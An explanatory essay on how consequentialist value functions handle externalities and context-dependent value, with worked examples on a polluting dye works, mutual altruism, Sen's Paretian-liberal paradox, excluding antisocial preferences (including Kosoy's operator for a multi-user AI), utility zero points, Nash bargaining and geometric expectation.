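# Whether consequentialist value functions can represent externalities and context-dependent value

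## What are value functions, externalities and context-dependent value?

A value function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Consequentialism is the view in moral philosophy that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. An agent can combine the two to make decisions by scoring the outcome of each available act and choosing the act with the highest score. Economists use the same method to model consumers and firms, and engineers use a version of it when they specify what a learning system should maximise.

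Externalities and context-dependent value both seem hard to represent with a value function. One person's choice often affects someone else who had no say in it, and economists call such an effect an externality. Value can also depend on context. The same thing can be worth a lot in one situation and nothing in another, so it is hard to see which number it should get. Whether a value function can represent either depends first on what its numbers mean.

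### Preferences and utility

Decision theorists start from an agent's preferences and derive numerical values from them. They write A ≼ B when the agent finds B at least as desirable as A. To be an ordering, this relation must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.

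Philosophers dispute both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) suggests that someone might reasonably decline to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. They will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. Each trade fits their preferences, but they end up with A again and less money.

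If there are finitely many options and the preferences over them are complete and transitive, some function u represents those preferences, meaning that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. Such a utility is *ordinal*. Only the order of its numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 900 represent the same preferences. Order alone is not enough for choices under risk. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble then ranks higher.

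Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got more informative numbers by using people's preferences about gambles. Suppose you would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. Suppose also that a certain trip to Bangkok is exactly as attractive to you as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up your scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = ¼·0 + ¾·1 = ¾. A utility that measures distances between options in this way is *cardinal*.

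Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when this works. They added two axioms to completeness and transitivity. By *continuity*, if B lies between A and C in the ordering, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. By *independence*, if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with B and some third prize C is at least as good as the same lottery with A in B's place. An agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms ranks them as if by expected utility,

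EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(Oₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ. The converse holds too. The function u is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant: if u fits the preferences, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The holiday-maker's 0, ¾, 1 could as well be 1, 4, 5, which is 4u + 1. *Social Welfare Orderings*, a chapter from a textbook of welfare economics, compares this freedom to that between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

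A change of scale preserves comparisons of differences, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either set of numbers. It does not preserve ratios such as "twice as good" or the position of zero, which matters for some questions but not others. The theorem also gives each person a separate scale. Two people can rank the cities the same way and both answer 3/4, even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Adding one person's utility to another's therefore requires a further assumption that links their scales, and this need arises when a choice affects third parties.

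The phrase "value function" has a second meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. There, a value function predicts the total reward the system will collect from a given situation onward if it keeps behaving in a given way. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. A strong position in the middle of the game then has a high predicted reward, although the program gets nothing for reaching it. From here on, "value function" means only a function that scores outcomes, and the reinforcement learning prediction is called "expected return", its other name.

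### Consequentialism and utilitarianism

The definition of consequentialism leaves open which outcomes are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of someone who thinks an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. This view is silly, but it is still consequentialist. Utilitarianism defines the good as total welfare, with each person's welfare counting equally.

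The same entry divides the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into at least eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. A consequentialist can drop the claim that pleasure is the only good and count knowledge or friendship as well. They can also rank whole worlds directly instead of adding up the parts of each outcome, or give extra weight to the worst off. An argument against summing welfare is therefore an argument against utilitarianism, but it may not apply to other consequentialist value functions. Philosophers disagree about which theories count as consequentialist. Some include only theories on which everyone ranks outcomes alike, while others also include theories on which the ranking depends on who is acting.

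What is good for Jack need not be good, full stop, and this distinction also bears on externalities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes an account, which John Rawls attributed to utilitarians, on which goodness, full stop, is the sum of what is good for each person. A firm that maximises profit scores outcomes by what is good for its owner. A utilitarian official looking at the same firm also scores outcomes, but by the sum of what is good for each person.

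### What counts as an externality

Picture a dye works upstream of a laundry. The more dye the works produces, the dirtier the river, and the more the laundry spends on getting its linen clean. In symbols, an externality is present when A's utility has the form

u_A(x_A, y_B),

where A chooses x_A but B chooses y_B, and A has neither agreed to B's choice nor received or made any payment for it. The laundry is A, the dye works is B, and y_B is the output of dye. Helpful effects count as well. The economist George Stigler gave the example of an attractive lawn, which pleases the neighbours free of charge.

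The formula alone would count far too many things as externalities. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) traces economists' attempts to narrow it. James Buchanan and William Stubblebine stressed that another person controls the variable, James Meade that the affected parties have not fully consented, and William Baumol and Wallace Oates that no one pays compensation. Barter shows why the extra conditions matter. If you and I swap apples for nuts, my utility depends on how many nuts you hand over, and in 1976 Walter Heller and David Starrett classed barter as an externality for that reason. Berta objects that a trader can always refuse the swap, an option the laundry does not have with the dye.

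Ezra Mishan also required that the effect be unintended. On his view, someone who pours acid into a distillery's stream out of malice has not created an externality. The definition used here omits this condition because the laundry's bills are the same whether the owner of the dye works is spiteful or indifferent.

Economists call an effect that works only through prices a *pecuniary* externality. Suppose a second dye works opens and the price of dye falls. The first owner loses money through somebody else's choice, without consent or compensation, but each pound the owner loses on a sale is a pound that a customer keeps. Dye in the river, by contrast, imposes a cost on the laundry, in extra soap and labour, that no one else receives as a gain. Jacob Viner drew this distinction in 1931, and economists have since mostly kept the word "externality" on its own for effects like the dye in the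 river. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes pecuniary effects as synonymous with general market interdependence.

It is still unclear exactly what counts as an externality. People spend money to support laws against private conduct that never directly affects them, so they evidently care about it. In *The Organization of Economic Activity*, Arrow (1969) asked, but did not answer, whether economists must therefore count such conduct as an externality, or whether, in the spirit of Mill, some preferences about other people's lives should not count in social policy.

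### The dye works in numbers

Suppose the dye works earns 12q − q² thousand pounds from producing q units of dye, and each unit does 4 thousand pounds of damage to the laundry.

| Output q | Owner's profit, 12q − q² | Damage to laundry, 4q | Total, 8q − q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 7 | 35 | 28 | 7 |

An owner who considers only profit increases output until a little more dye adds no profit, which happens where 12 − 2q = 0, at q = 6. Profit is then 36 and damage to the laundry is 24, so the two businesses together gain 12. Their combined gain, 8q − q², is highest where 8 − 2q = 0, at q = 4. Profit there is 32 and damage is 16, so the combined gain is 16. Raising output from 4 to 6 earns the owner 4 more but costs the laundry 8 more.

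The "total" column assumes that a pound to the owner matters as much as a pound to the laundry, which is a value judgement. In economics, a social welfare function is a rule that combines everyone's welfare into a single score. The utilitarian rule adds up the individual welfare levels. *Social Welfare Orderings* also describes a rule that multiplies them and one that counts only the welfare of the worst-off household.

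### Pareto efficiency and the two welfare theorems

Economists have a weaker test that avoids comparing one person's gain with another's loss. An allocation is Pareto efficient, in Arrow's definition, if no other allocation would make everyone better off. (A stricter version asks that no alternative help someone while hurting nobody.)

Output of 6 fails this test if the two businesses can pay each other. If the dye works cuts back to 4 and the laundry pays it 6, the owner has 32 + 6 = 38, up from 36, and the laundry's costs are 16 + 6 = 22, down from 24. If payments are ruled out, output of 6 passes, because any cut leaves the owner worse off. So whether an output is inefficient depends on which alternatives are feasible. The test also does not measure fairness. A payment of 5 would have been better for the laundry and a payment of 7 better for the owner, yet both arrangements are efficient.

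By the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if all individuals and firms take prices as given and markets cover everything that affects anyone's utility or production. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone has made their best choice and supply matches demand.

The second theorem, a converse of the first, needs the further assumption that preferences and technology are *convex*. Preferences are convex if a household never finds an average of two bundles of goods worse than both of them. Technology is convex if a firm that can carry out either of two production plans can also carry out an average of them. Under these conditions, a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation after a suitable redistribution of what people start with. The redistribution must be made through lump sums, which do not vary with anything the payer does.

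The first theorem fails when there are externalities, and the proof for an economy of firms in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *Welfare Economics* (1987) shows why. Suppose a rival production plan yielded more of some good and no less of any other. At positive market prices, the rival plan would be worth more in total, so at least one firm would make more profit from its part in that plan than it makes now. But every firm has already chosen its most profitable option, so no such plan exists. This argument assumes that each firm could switch to its part in the rival plan without any other firm changing what it does. The laundry could not, because its part is to wash the same linen with less soap, which is possible only if the dye works cuts its output.

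Arrow attributed the problem to a missing market, since nobody buys or sells the laundry's clean water. In his model, each person's effect on each other person becomes a commodity with its own price, which makes n²m commodities for n people and m goods. With these markets, the first theorem applies again. Arrow doubted that they would work, because each would have only one buyer and one seller, so competition could not set the right price. Taxes and bargaining are the better-known remedies.

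### Worth that varies with circumstances

A thing has context-dependent value when its worth varies with the circumstances. An umbrella is an everyday example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a stroll with or without one to explain how Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, set up choices. Without an umbrella, the stroll is very comfortable on a dry day but miserable in rain. With an umbrella, it is comfortable in either weather, though a little less pleasant in the sun than it would be without one.

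If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 0 and 7, carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 3 on a dry day and raises it by 7 on a wet one, so no single number is the value of carrying it. A function of both umbrella and weather can represent both effects. It can also guide the choice when the weather is uncertain. If the chance of rain is p, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 10(1 − p), which is less than the 7 from carrying it whenever p is above 0.3.

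The example works because the outcomes are described in the right way. Savage required an outcome to be equally desirable in every state of the world where it occurs. "A stroll without an umbrella" breaks that rule because its desirability depends on the weather, which "a miserable wet stroll" already specifies. The umbrella is also an easy case because people value it *instrumentally*, as a way to stay dry. The method is harder to apply to things that seem good in themselves but seem better alongside some things than others.

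### Three questions

Asking whether value functions can represent externalities and context-dependent value involves three questions: whether a function with the right values exists, whether anyone can write it down or learn it, and whether the agent will follow it. The answers differ in the dye works example. If the total is what matters, the right function exists and is 8q − q². Writing it down or learning it requires knowing that the damage is 4 per unit, and the owner has never seen the laundry's accounts. Even an owner who knows the formula has an incentive not to follow it, because the owner earns 36 at an output of 6 and only 32 at an output of 4. The umbrella example doesn't raise this last problem, since the person who decides whether to carry the umbrella is also the one who gets wet.

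## Can a utility function include what happens to other people?

The formula 8q − q² gives the right answer for the dye works because it includes the laundry's losses as well as the owner's profit. The same approach works for any externality, because the definition of a utility function allows its input to describe everybody's situation, not just that of the person whose utility it measures.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) gives the example of three people who each have a private world. The state of the whole world is a triple (a, b, c), with one entry per person. If each person's utility depends only on their own entry, nobody has any reason to mind whether someone else sleeps on their back or their belly. But if a man snores only when he lies on his back, and his wife sleeps beside him, her utility depends on his entry as well as her own. If he is in hospital with an injury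 that will heal only if he sleeps on his belly, the nurse's utility depends on his entry too. These functions have more inputs, but they are still ordinary utility functions.

A social ranking that counts everyone's welfare covers all such effects, since anything that alters someone's welfare alters one of the ranking's inputs. Adding the welfare levels together does lose information about who gains and who loses. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams complain that utilitarians treat people like individual petrol tanks in an estimate of national petrol consumption. When the dye works raises its output from 4 to 6, the sum falls by 4, and it would fall by the same amount if the laundry had the owner's gain and the owner had the laundry's loss. But the sum still includes the harm to the laundry, which is all that representing an externality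 requires.

### Why markets fail anyway

The laundry's utility depends on the dye in the river, but the dye works still produces 6 units. Arrow attributes this problem to the lack of a price for the effect, and including the effect in a utility function does not create one.

Suppose a rose bush costs £10. You would pay £7 to have one in your front garden. Your neighbour's utility function includes your garden, and they would pay £4 to see the bush there. The bush is worth £11 to the two of you, but you don't buy it, because it is worth only £7 to you and you have no way to collect your neighbour's £4.

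If Arrow's missing markets existed, the bush would count as two goods, a bush for you and a view for your neighbour. In an efficient allocation, the separate prices add up to the price of the original good. You might pay £6.50 and your neighbour £3.50, and you would both be better off than with no bush.

A market in views needs a way to exclude people who do not pay, and it is hard to stop a neighbour looking over the hedge. Exclusion is impossible with clean air, because no supplier can clean the air for one household and leave it dirty next door. Even where exclusion is possible, each market still has only one buyer and one seller, a problem Arrow illustrated with a lighthouse. If the keeper knows when each ship needs the light, and only one ship is ever in range, the keeper can switch the light off for any ship that has not paid. But the keeper and the captain must still haggle over the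 fee, and if haggling costs enough, it may be most efficient to give the light away.

Concern for other people can have some of the same effects as a price. Suppose the owner of the dye works gives the laundry's losses a weight of w, where 0 is indifference and 1 is full concern. The owner then maximises 12q − q² − 4wq, which is highest at q = 6 − 2w. With a weight of one half, output falls from 6 to 5. With full concern it falls to 4, which maximises the combined gain without any payment.

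### When people care about each other

Concern often runs in both directions, and the definitions can then become circular. Let x₁ and x₂ be the *personal welfare* of two people, meaning how well each one's own life goes, leaving aside any concern for the other. Suppose the first person also cares about the second's utility, with weight a, and the second cares about the first's, with weight b:

U₁ = x₁ + a·U₂

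U₂ = x₂ + b·U₁

To find U₁ we need U₂, and to find U₂ we need U₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = x₁ + a·x₂ + ab·U₁. Collecting the U₁ terms and dividing gives

U₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂) / (1 − ab),

and the same steps give U₂ = (x₂ + b·x₁) / (1 − ab).

If both weights are 0.5 and both people have a personal welfare of 10, then U₁ = 15/0.75 = 20, and U₂ is also 20. We can also calculate U₁ step by step. The first person gets 10 from their own welfare, 5 from caring about the second person's 10, 2.5 from caring about the second person's concern for them, and so on. The series 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … also sums to 20.

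The circle doubles these numbers, but as long as ab is below 1, dividing by 1 − ab only changes the scale of U₁. The first person therefore makes the same choices as someone who maximises x₁ + 0.5·x₂.

Both utilities grow quickly as ab approaches 1. With both weights at 0.9, each person's utility is 100, and at 0.99 it is 1,000. When both weights reach 1, the equations become U₁ = 10 + U₂ and U₂ = 10 + U₁. Substituting one into the other gives U₁ = U₁ + 20, which is impossible. When ab is greater than 1, the equations have a solution again, but it makes no sense. If both weights are 2, each utility is 30/(1 − 4) = −10, and any rise in either person's welfare makes both utilities fall.

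Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when larger groups avoid this problem, using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. The condition, as *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) states it, is that the utilities can be rescaled so that, for each person, small changes in everyone else's utility have a total effect of less than 1. For two people who wish each other well, this means ab < 1. One of the weights can exceed 1. If a = 2 and b = 0.25, then ab = 0.5 and the equations have a sensible solution, even though the first person gives the second's utility twice the weight of their own welfare.

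Perfect altruism is still easy to represent, because two people who each value the other's welfare exactly as much as their own can both maximise x₁ + x₂. The equations break down at a = b = 1 because each person's utility contains the whole of the other's, including the part that consists of concern for the first person. Kaarel Hänni avoids the circle in the essay *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* by making people care about each other's personal welfare instead of each other's utility. Person i's utility is

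uᵢ = xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone else and wᵢⱼ is how much i cares about j. No utilities appear on the right-hand side, so the formula works whatever the weights are.

### Counting the same benefit more than once

It is less clear what a social planner should do with these utilities. Hänni gives the example of two parents who are considering splitting the cost of an expensive toy for their child. The toy is worth 10 to the child, and paying half the price costs each parent 9. Each parent cares about the child's welfare as much as their own but not about the other parent's, and the child is selfish.

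| | Change in personal welfare | Change in utility, including concern |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | −9 | −9 + 10 = 1 |
| Second parent | −9 | −9 + 10 = 1 |
| Child | 10 | 10 |
| Total | −8 | 12 |

All three favour buying the toy, yet their total personal welfare would fall by 8. The total in the right-hand column is positive because it counts the child's 10 three times, once for the child and once for each parent. The same can happen when the child isn't selfish. In another of Hänni's examples, each parent loses 5, the child gains 9, and the child and each parent care about each other with a weight of 0.8. Each parent's utility rises by 2.2 and the child's by 1, but total personal welfare falls by 1.

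Hänni thinks the planner should add up personal welfare. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng likewise argued that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious. One reason to agree is that adding up full utilities favours the popular. The welfare of someone with ten friends, each of whom gives it a weight of 0.5, counts 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 times, while a hermit's counts once. A planner who used that total would let the hermit suffer a pain of 5 to spare the popular person a pain of 1. If everyone receives the same amount of concern, the two totals rank outcomes the same way, because each gives everyone's welfare equal weight.

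The counterargument is that the parents want their child to have the toy and are willing to pay for it. A planner who goes by personal welfare would rank the purchase below no purchase, although everybody affected prefers it. This ranking violates the *weak Pareto principle*, under which one outcome is socially better than another if everyone strictly prefers it. The conflict is general. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2024) recounts Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's 2001 proof that a social ranking cannot satisfy both this principle and continuity if it depends on anything besides people's utilities. Continuity here means that a small enough change to an outcome never reverses a strict ranking.

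Another of Hänni's examples, with numbers filled in, helps explain the proof. Ten people each care about an eleventh as much as about themselves, and the eleventh gives each of the ten a weight of 0.1. A proposal would give the eleventh 1 and take 1 from each of the others. The ten are indifferent, since −1 + 1 = 0, and so is the eleventh, since 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. Total personal welfare falls by 9, so a planner who goes by that total rejects the proposal. If the proposal also added 0.1 to everyone's personal welfare, all eleven would strictly favour it, but the total would still fall by 7.9 and the planner would reject it. Hänni uses the original version against John Harsanyi, an economist whose argument for utilitarianism assumes that society should be indifferent whenever all its members are.

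The choice between the totals also depends on what the parents get out of the purchase. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi argued that parents who make sacrifices for their children act mainly for the children's happiness, and that any pleasure of their own is secondary. If the parents in Hänni's example get no such pleasure, each is worse off by 9. If each also gets 5 from watching the child play, each loses only 4, and the total is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. Ng's proposal keeps this pleasure in the total and removes only the concern that makes someone's preferences differ from their own welfare.

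Personal welfare therefore seems the better measure of how well the family is doing, while the sum of utilities measures how fully its members get what they want. A planner could accept this and still think the parents have a right to buy the toy.

### Two readers and one book

People's preferences about each other's lives are often less kind than those of the parents. Arrow asked whether social policy should count such preferences when the conduct is private. A year later, Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) proved that such preferences can make the weak Pareto principle conflict with even a very limited form of personal liberty.

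Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude and a libertine. The prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, followed by the prude reading it, and then the libertine reading it. The libertine's first choice is for the prude to read it, followed by the libertine reading it, and then nobody reading it.

Sen required a social ranking to satisfy the weak Pareto principle and a condition he called minimal liberalism. Under minimal liberalism, at least two people each have a pair of outcomes that society must rank as they do. The natural pairs here are the ones that differ only in what one person reads:

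- The prude settles whether the prude reads the book or nobody does, so "nobody reads" ranks above "the prude reads".
- The libertine settles whether the libertine reads the book or nobody does, so "the libertine reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
- Both people prefer "the prude reads" to "the libertine reads", so by the weak Pareto principle it ranks higher.

These rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. No value function can represent a cycle, because the value of each of the three outcomes would have to be higher than itself.

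Suppose the prude loses 2 units of utility from reading the book and 5 if the libertine reads it. The libertine gains 2 from reading it and 5 if the prude reads it.

| Outcome | Prude's utility | Libertine's utility | Total | Total without preferences about the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prude reads | −2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The libertine reads | −5 | 2 | −3 | 2 |

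The two totals rank the outcomes in opposite orders. The first satisfies the weak Pareto principle but overrides each person's control over their own reading. The second preserves that control but ranks "the libertine reads" above "the prude reads", although both people prefer the reverse. A value function can represent either ranking, but none can satisfy all of Sen's requirements.

The conflict would not arise if both people cared only about their own reading. The prude would leave the book alone, the libertine would read it, and neither would object. Philosophers call this solution *domain restriction* because it limits the preferences a theory has to handle. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004), Christian List questions how easily defenders of Philip Pettit's "republican" account of freedom could use it. On that account, people are free only if their choices do not depend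 on other people's goodwill, so a liberty they would lose if their neighbours became meddlesome would not be enough.

Others had hoped to weaken the paradox by defining rights in a way that reflects how each person understands events, since a prude and a libertine may describe the same book differently. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when they are defined this way.

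Sen and Williams suggest giving up the Pareto principle instead. They argue that the strength of a desire need not determine its moral importance. The prude may care more about what the libertine reads than about their own reading, but has a right to control only their own. The economist James Mirrlees accepts part of this argument in the same volume. He proposes ignoring some such effects when the person who minds could simply decide not to be unhappy about them.

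### Which preferences to leave out

Harsanyi proposed a more definite rule in his essay for *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, that a planner should leave out antisocial preferences, "such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He thought our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of spite. He wrote that malicious people remain members of the moral community, but that the hostile part of their personality is excluded.

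This rule would not clearly settle the case of the book, because the prude may bear the libertine no ill will and sincerely believe that the book would harm them. In 1992 Harsanyi suggested excluding all *external* preferences, meaning preferences about other people's lives, from the social utility function. This would exclude the prude's preference, but also the preferences that come from the parents' love for their child. The planner can approve the toy under the narrower rule, but the total is −8 under the wider one.

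Some utilitarians would exclude neither. Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart as an opponent, and Sen and Williams describe R. M. Hare as treating all desires and ideals as different only in strength. Hare does correct preferences that rest on ignorance or confusion, but this need not remove malice, since a well-informed person can still be spiteful.

Sen and Williams also doubt that any formal rule could pick out the antisocial preferences. Two runners who want the same medal have preferences that cannot both be satisfied, but neither runner is malicious. A rule that excluded any desire for other people's preferences to go unsatisfied would also exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that his real reason for excluding antisocial preferences is moral, and that no purely formal test captures it. Harsanyi came close to conceding this. He noted that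 the philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed to disregard all "illegitimate" interests but gave no clear criterion for them, and said that a satisfactory theory of which interests are illegitimate would be a major step forward.

The exclusion also makes utility harder to measure. Harsanyi measured utility by people's choices between gambles, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, and those choices reflect all of a person's motives together. To find a spiteful person's utilities without the spite, someone has to work out which gambles that person would then accept, and nobody has observed those choices.

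The objection that the standard comes from outside the utilities seems correct, but it also applies to the alternatives. Counting malice at full strength is a moral decision too, and people's utilities do not determine whether to make it. Anyone who writes a social value function has to make a moral decision of this kind.

Excluding every external preference avoids the need to judge motives, but it requires a boundary between one person's life and everyone else's. The wife who complains about snoring is concerned with her own sleep, so her preference is included. Preferences about family are harder to classify. Harsanyi notes that Derek Parfit, James Griffin and T. M. Scanlon suggest that a person's utility should depend only on things that significantly affect that person's own life, and that they would count the welfare of family and close friends among those things.

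Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed an operator that draws the boundary around experiences. Kosoy imagines a powerful AI that serves many users and resolves their disagreements by a form of bargaining. Each user i has a history of experiences xᵢ. The other users' experiences are x₋ᵢ, and y stands for everything else that the users care about but cannot observe directly. The operator, which Kosoy calls "denosing", replaces the user's utility function u with

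(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y),

where x′ ranges over all the experiences that the other users could have. The new function scores every outcome as if the other users were having whatever experiences user i would most like them to have. Their actual experiences no longer affect the score.

The new function gives the prude 0 for not reading the book and −2 for reading it, whatever the libertine does. It gives the libertine 7 for reading it and 5 for not reading it, both on the assumption that the prude has read it. With only one copy available, both do best if the libertine reads the book.

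Kosoy uses these functions only in a first round of bargaining. A second round uses the original utilities, and if the users fail to agree, they keep the first round's outcome. In the example, the first round ends with the libertine reading the book, but both would prefer the prude to read it. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, they switch to that outcome, and each gains 3. The procedure lets people trade away control over their own reading, and the result satisfies the Pareto principle.

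The first round better protects someone whom millions of people want to see suffer. Their hostility does not affect the first outcome, and the second round cannot leave the victim worse off than that outcome, because the victim can refuse to agree.

The protection has a gap because a user's own experiences can involve someone else's suffering. Suppose a user wants to experience every detail of an enemy's pain, and the AI can provide this only by simulating the enemy so closely that the simulation suffers. The operator leaves this wish in place because it concerns the user's own experiences. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a version based on a theory of which computations are physically running could exclude such wishes, but had not worked one out.

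## When does it matter where zero lies?

In the example of the two readers, both people had a utility of 0 when nobody read the book. This choice of zero doesn't affect the ranking by totals. If we add 100 to all of the prude's utilities, every total rises by 100 and the order stays the same.

The same is true under risk, since adding a constant to a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function doesn't change how it ranks gambles. In *Choosing the Zero Point*, LaVictoire (2020) imagines two utilitarians, Ursula with utility function U and Vader with V = U + 1. They make the same choice whenever they face the same options.

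LaVictoire thinks most people are less consistent, because they treat the world they are used to as zero. If they learn about terrible suffering nearby, they feel that the world has dropped far below zero. Some deny the suffering, some feel too guilty to let themselves be happy until it ends, and some despair. LaVictoire recommends moving zero to the world as it now appears, so that the discovery becomes a chance to do more good than seemed possible before. LaVictoire's evidence is mostly personal. Essays that condemned meat-eaters had less effect on LaVictoire than one by Rob Bensinger, which used the same arguments but presented animal welfare as an unusually good opportunity to help. If LaVictoire is right, the position of zero can affect whether people follow a value function, even though it doesn't change which actions score highest.

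The constant cancels in these cases because we add it the same number of times to every option. It may not cancel if we multiply utilities, compare populations of different sizes, or let a process stop early.

### Multiplying utilities

Suppose option X gives two people utilities of 1 and 9, and option Y gives them 4 and 4. The sum of the utilities favours X, but the product favours Y. Adding 10 to the first person's utility in both options makes the product favour X too, while the sum still favours X.

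| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Product | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Sum after adding 10 | 11 + 9 = 20 | 14 + 4 = 18 |
| Product after adding 10 | 11 × 9 = 99 | 14 × 4 = 56 |

The sums keep their order, but the product now favours X. In general, adding c to the first person's utility changes the product to

(u₁ + c)·u₂ = u₁u₂ + c·u₂.

The extra term is 9c in X and 4c in Y, so X overtakes Y once c is above 1.4. Stretching a scale doesn't change the ranking. If we multiply the first person's utilities by 10, for example, the products are 90 and 160, and Y still wins. A sum therefore requires a common unit for everyone's utility but no zero, while a product requires a zero for each person but no common unit.

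The product can also misrank outcomes if utilities are negative. Two people at −3 each have a product of 9, higher than the 4 they would have at 2 each. If one person is at −1 and the other at 5, the product is −5, and raising the second person to 6 lowers it to −6. A product is a sensible measure of welfare only if everyone's utility is positive.

We could make everyone's utility positive by adding a large constant to all of them, but this weakens the preference for equality. Adding c to both utilities gives

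(u₁ + c)(u₂ + c) = c² + c·(u₁ + u₂) + u₁u₂.

When c is large, the middle term, which depends only on the sum, determines the ranking. X overtakes Y once c is above 3.5.

### Zero in bargaining

John Nash's theory of bargaining gets its zeros from the *disagreement point*, which is what each person will have if they fail to agree. If these fallback utilities are d₁ and d₂, the Nash solution maximises

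(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

among the outcomes that leave neither person below their fallback. Adding 10 to the first person's whole scale raises u₁ and d₁ equally, so the constant cancels.

The disagreement point can greatly affect who gets what. Suppose the law lets the dye works put as much dye in the river as it likes. Without an agreement, it produces 6 units. Cutting output to 4 raises the combined gain from 12 to 16, so they have 4 to share. The product is highest when they share it equally, so the laundry pays the dye works 6. If the law instead lets the laundry forbid all dye, both have a fallback of 0 and there is 16 to share. Under their agreement, the dye works again produces 4 units, but it now pays the laundry 24, which covers the damage of 16 and leaves the laundry 8 better off.

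This zero is a fact about the situation, but it may be unfair. A person with a worse fallback tends to get less, and a bully could use a threat to make someone's fallback worse. In the choice between X and Y, if the first person's fallback drops from 0 to −10 while the second person's stays at 0, the Nash solution switches from Y to X and the first person gets 1 instead of 4.

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, adapted the product to judging outcomes for a whole society. They assumed that there is an "origin", one of the worst states for every individual, and multiplied people's gains over it. They proved that this is the only social welfare function that satisfies criteria they considered reasonable. Nobody can be worse off than in the worst state, so the gains are never negative, and threats don't affect them. But someone still has to choose the origin, which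 could be extinction or a lifetime of torture for everybody. The worse the chosen state is, the more closely the product follows the sum.

### Geometric rationality

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) considers how to combine people's preferences from behind a veil of ignorance, where you don't know which person you are. A utilitarian, who maximises average utility, needs the probability of being each person and a common unit of utility. An egalitarian, who maximises the utility of the worst-off person, needs a zero for each person and a common unit. Garrabrant has ideas for finding the probabilities and the zeros, but thinks the unit is harder to find.

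The Nash solution doesn't need a common unit. Garrabrant proves that, if everyone can have positive utility at once, there are units for which the utilitarian and the egalitarian can both choose the Nash solution. For example, suppose we can hold a lottery between X and Y. The product of the two people's expected utilities is highest when X has a probability of 4/15, which gives the first person 3.2 and the second about 5.33. If we choose new units that turn both of these numbers into 1, X becomes (0.3125, 1.6875) and Y becomes (1.25, 0.75). Both add up to 2, so the utilitarian is indifferent between all mixtures of X and Y. The egalitarian picks the mixture that gives each person 1, which is the Nash solution.

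In a second essay, Garrabrant (2022), in *The Geometric Expectation*, applies the same idea to uncertainty in general. The geometric expectation of a lottery raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G = u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂ × …

Gamblers who use the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to stake, maximise the geometric expectation of their wealth. Garrabrant calls such methods "geometric rationality" and suggests that people evolved to be inclined towards them.

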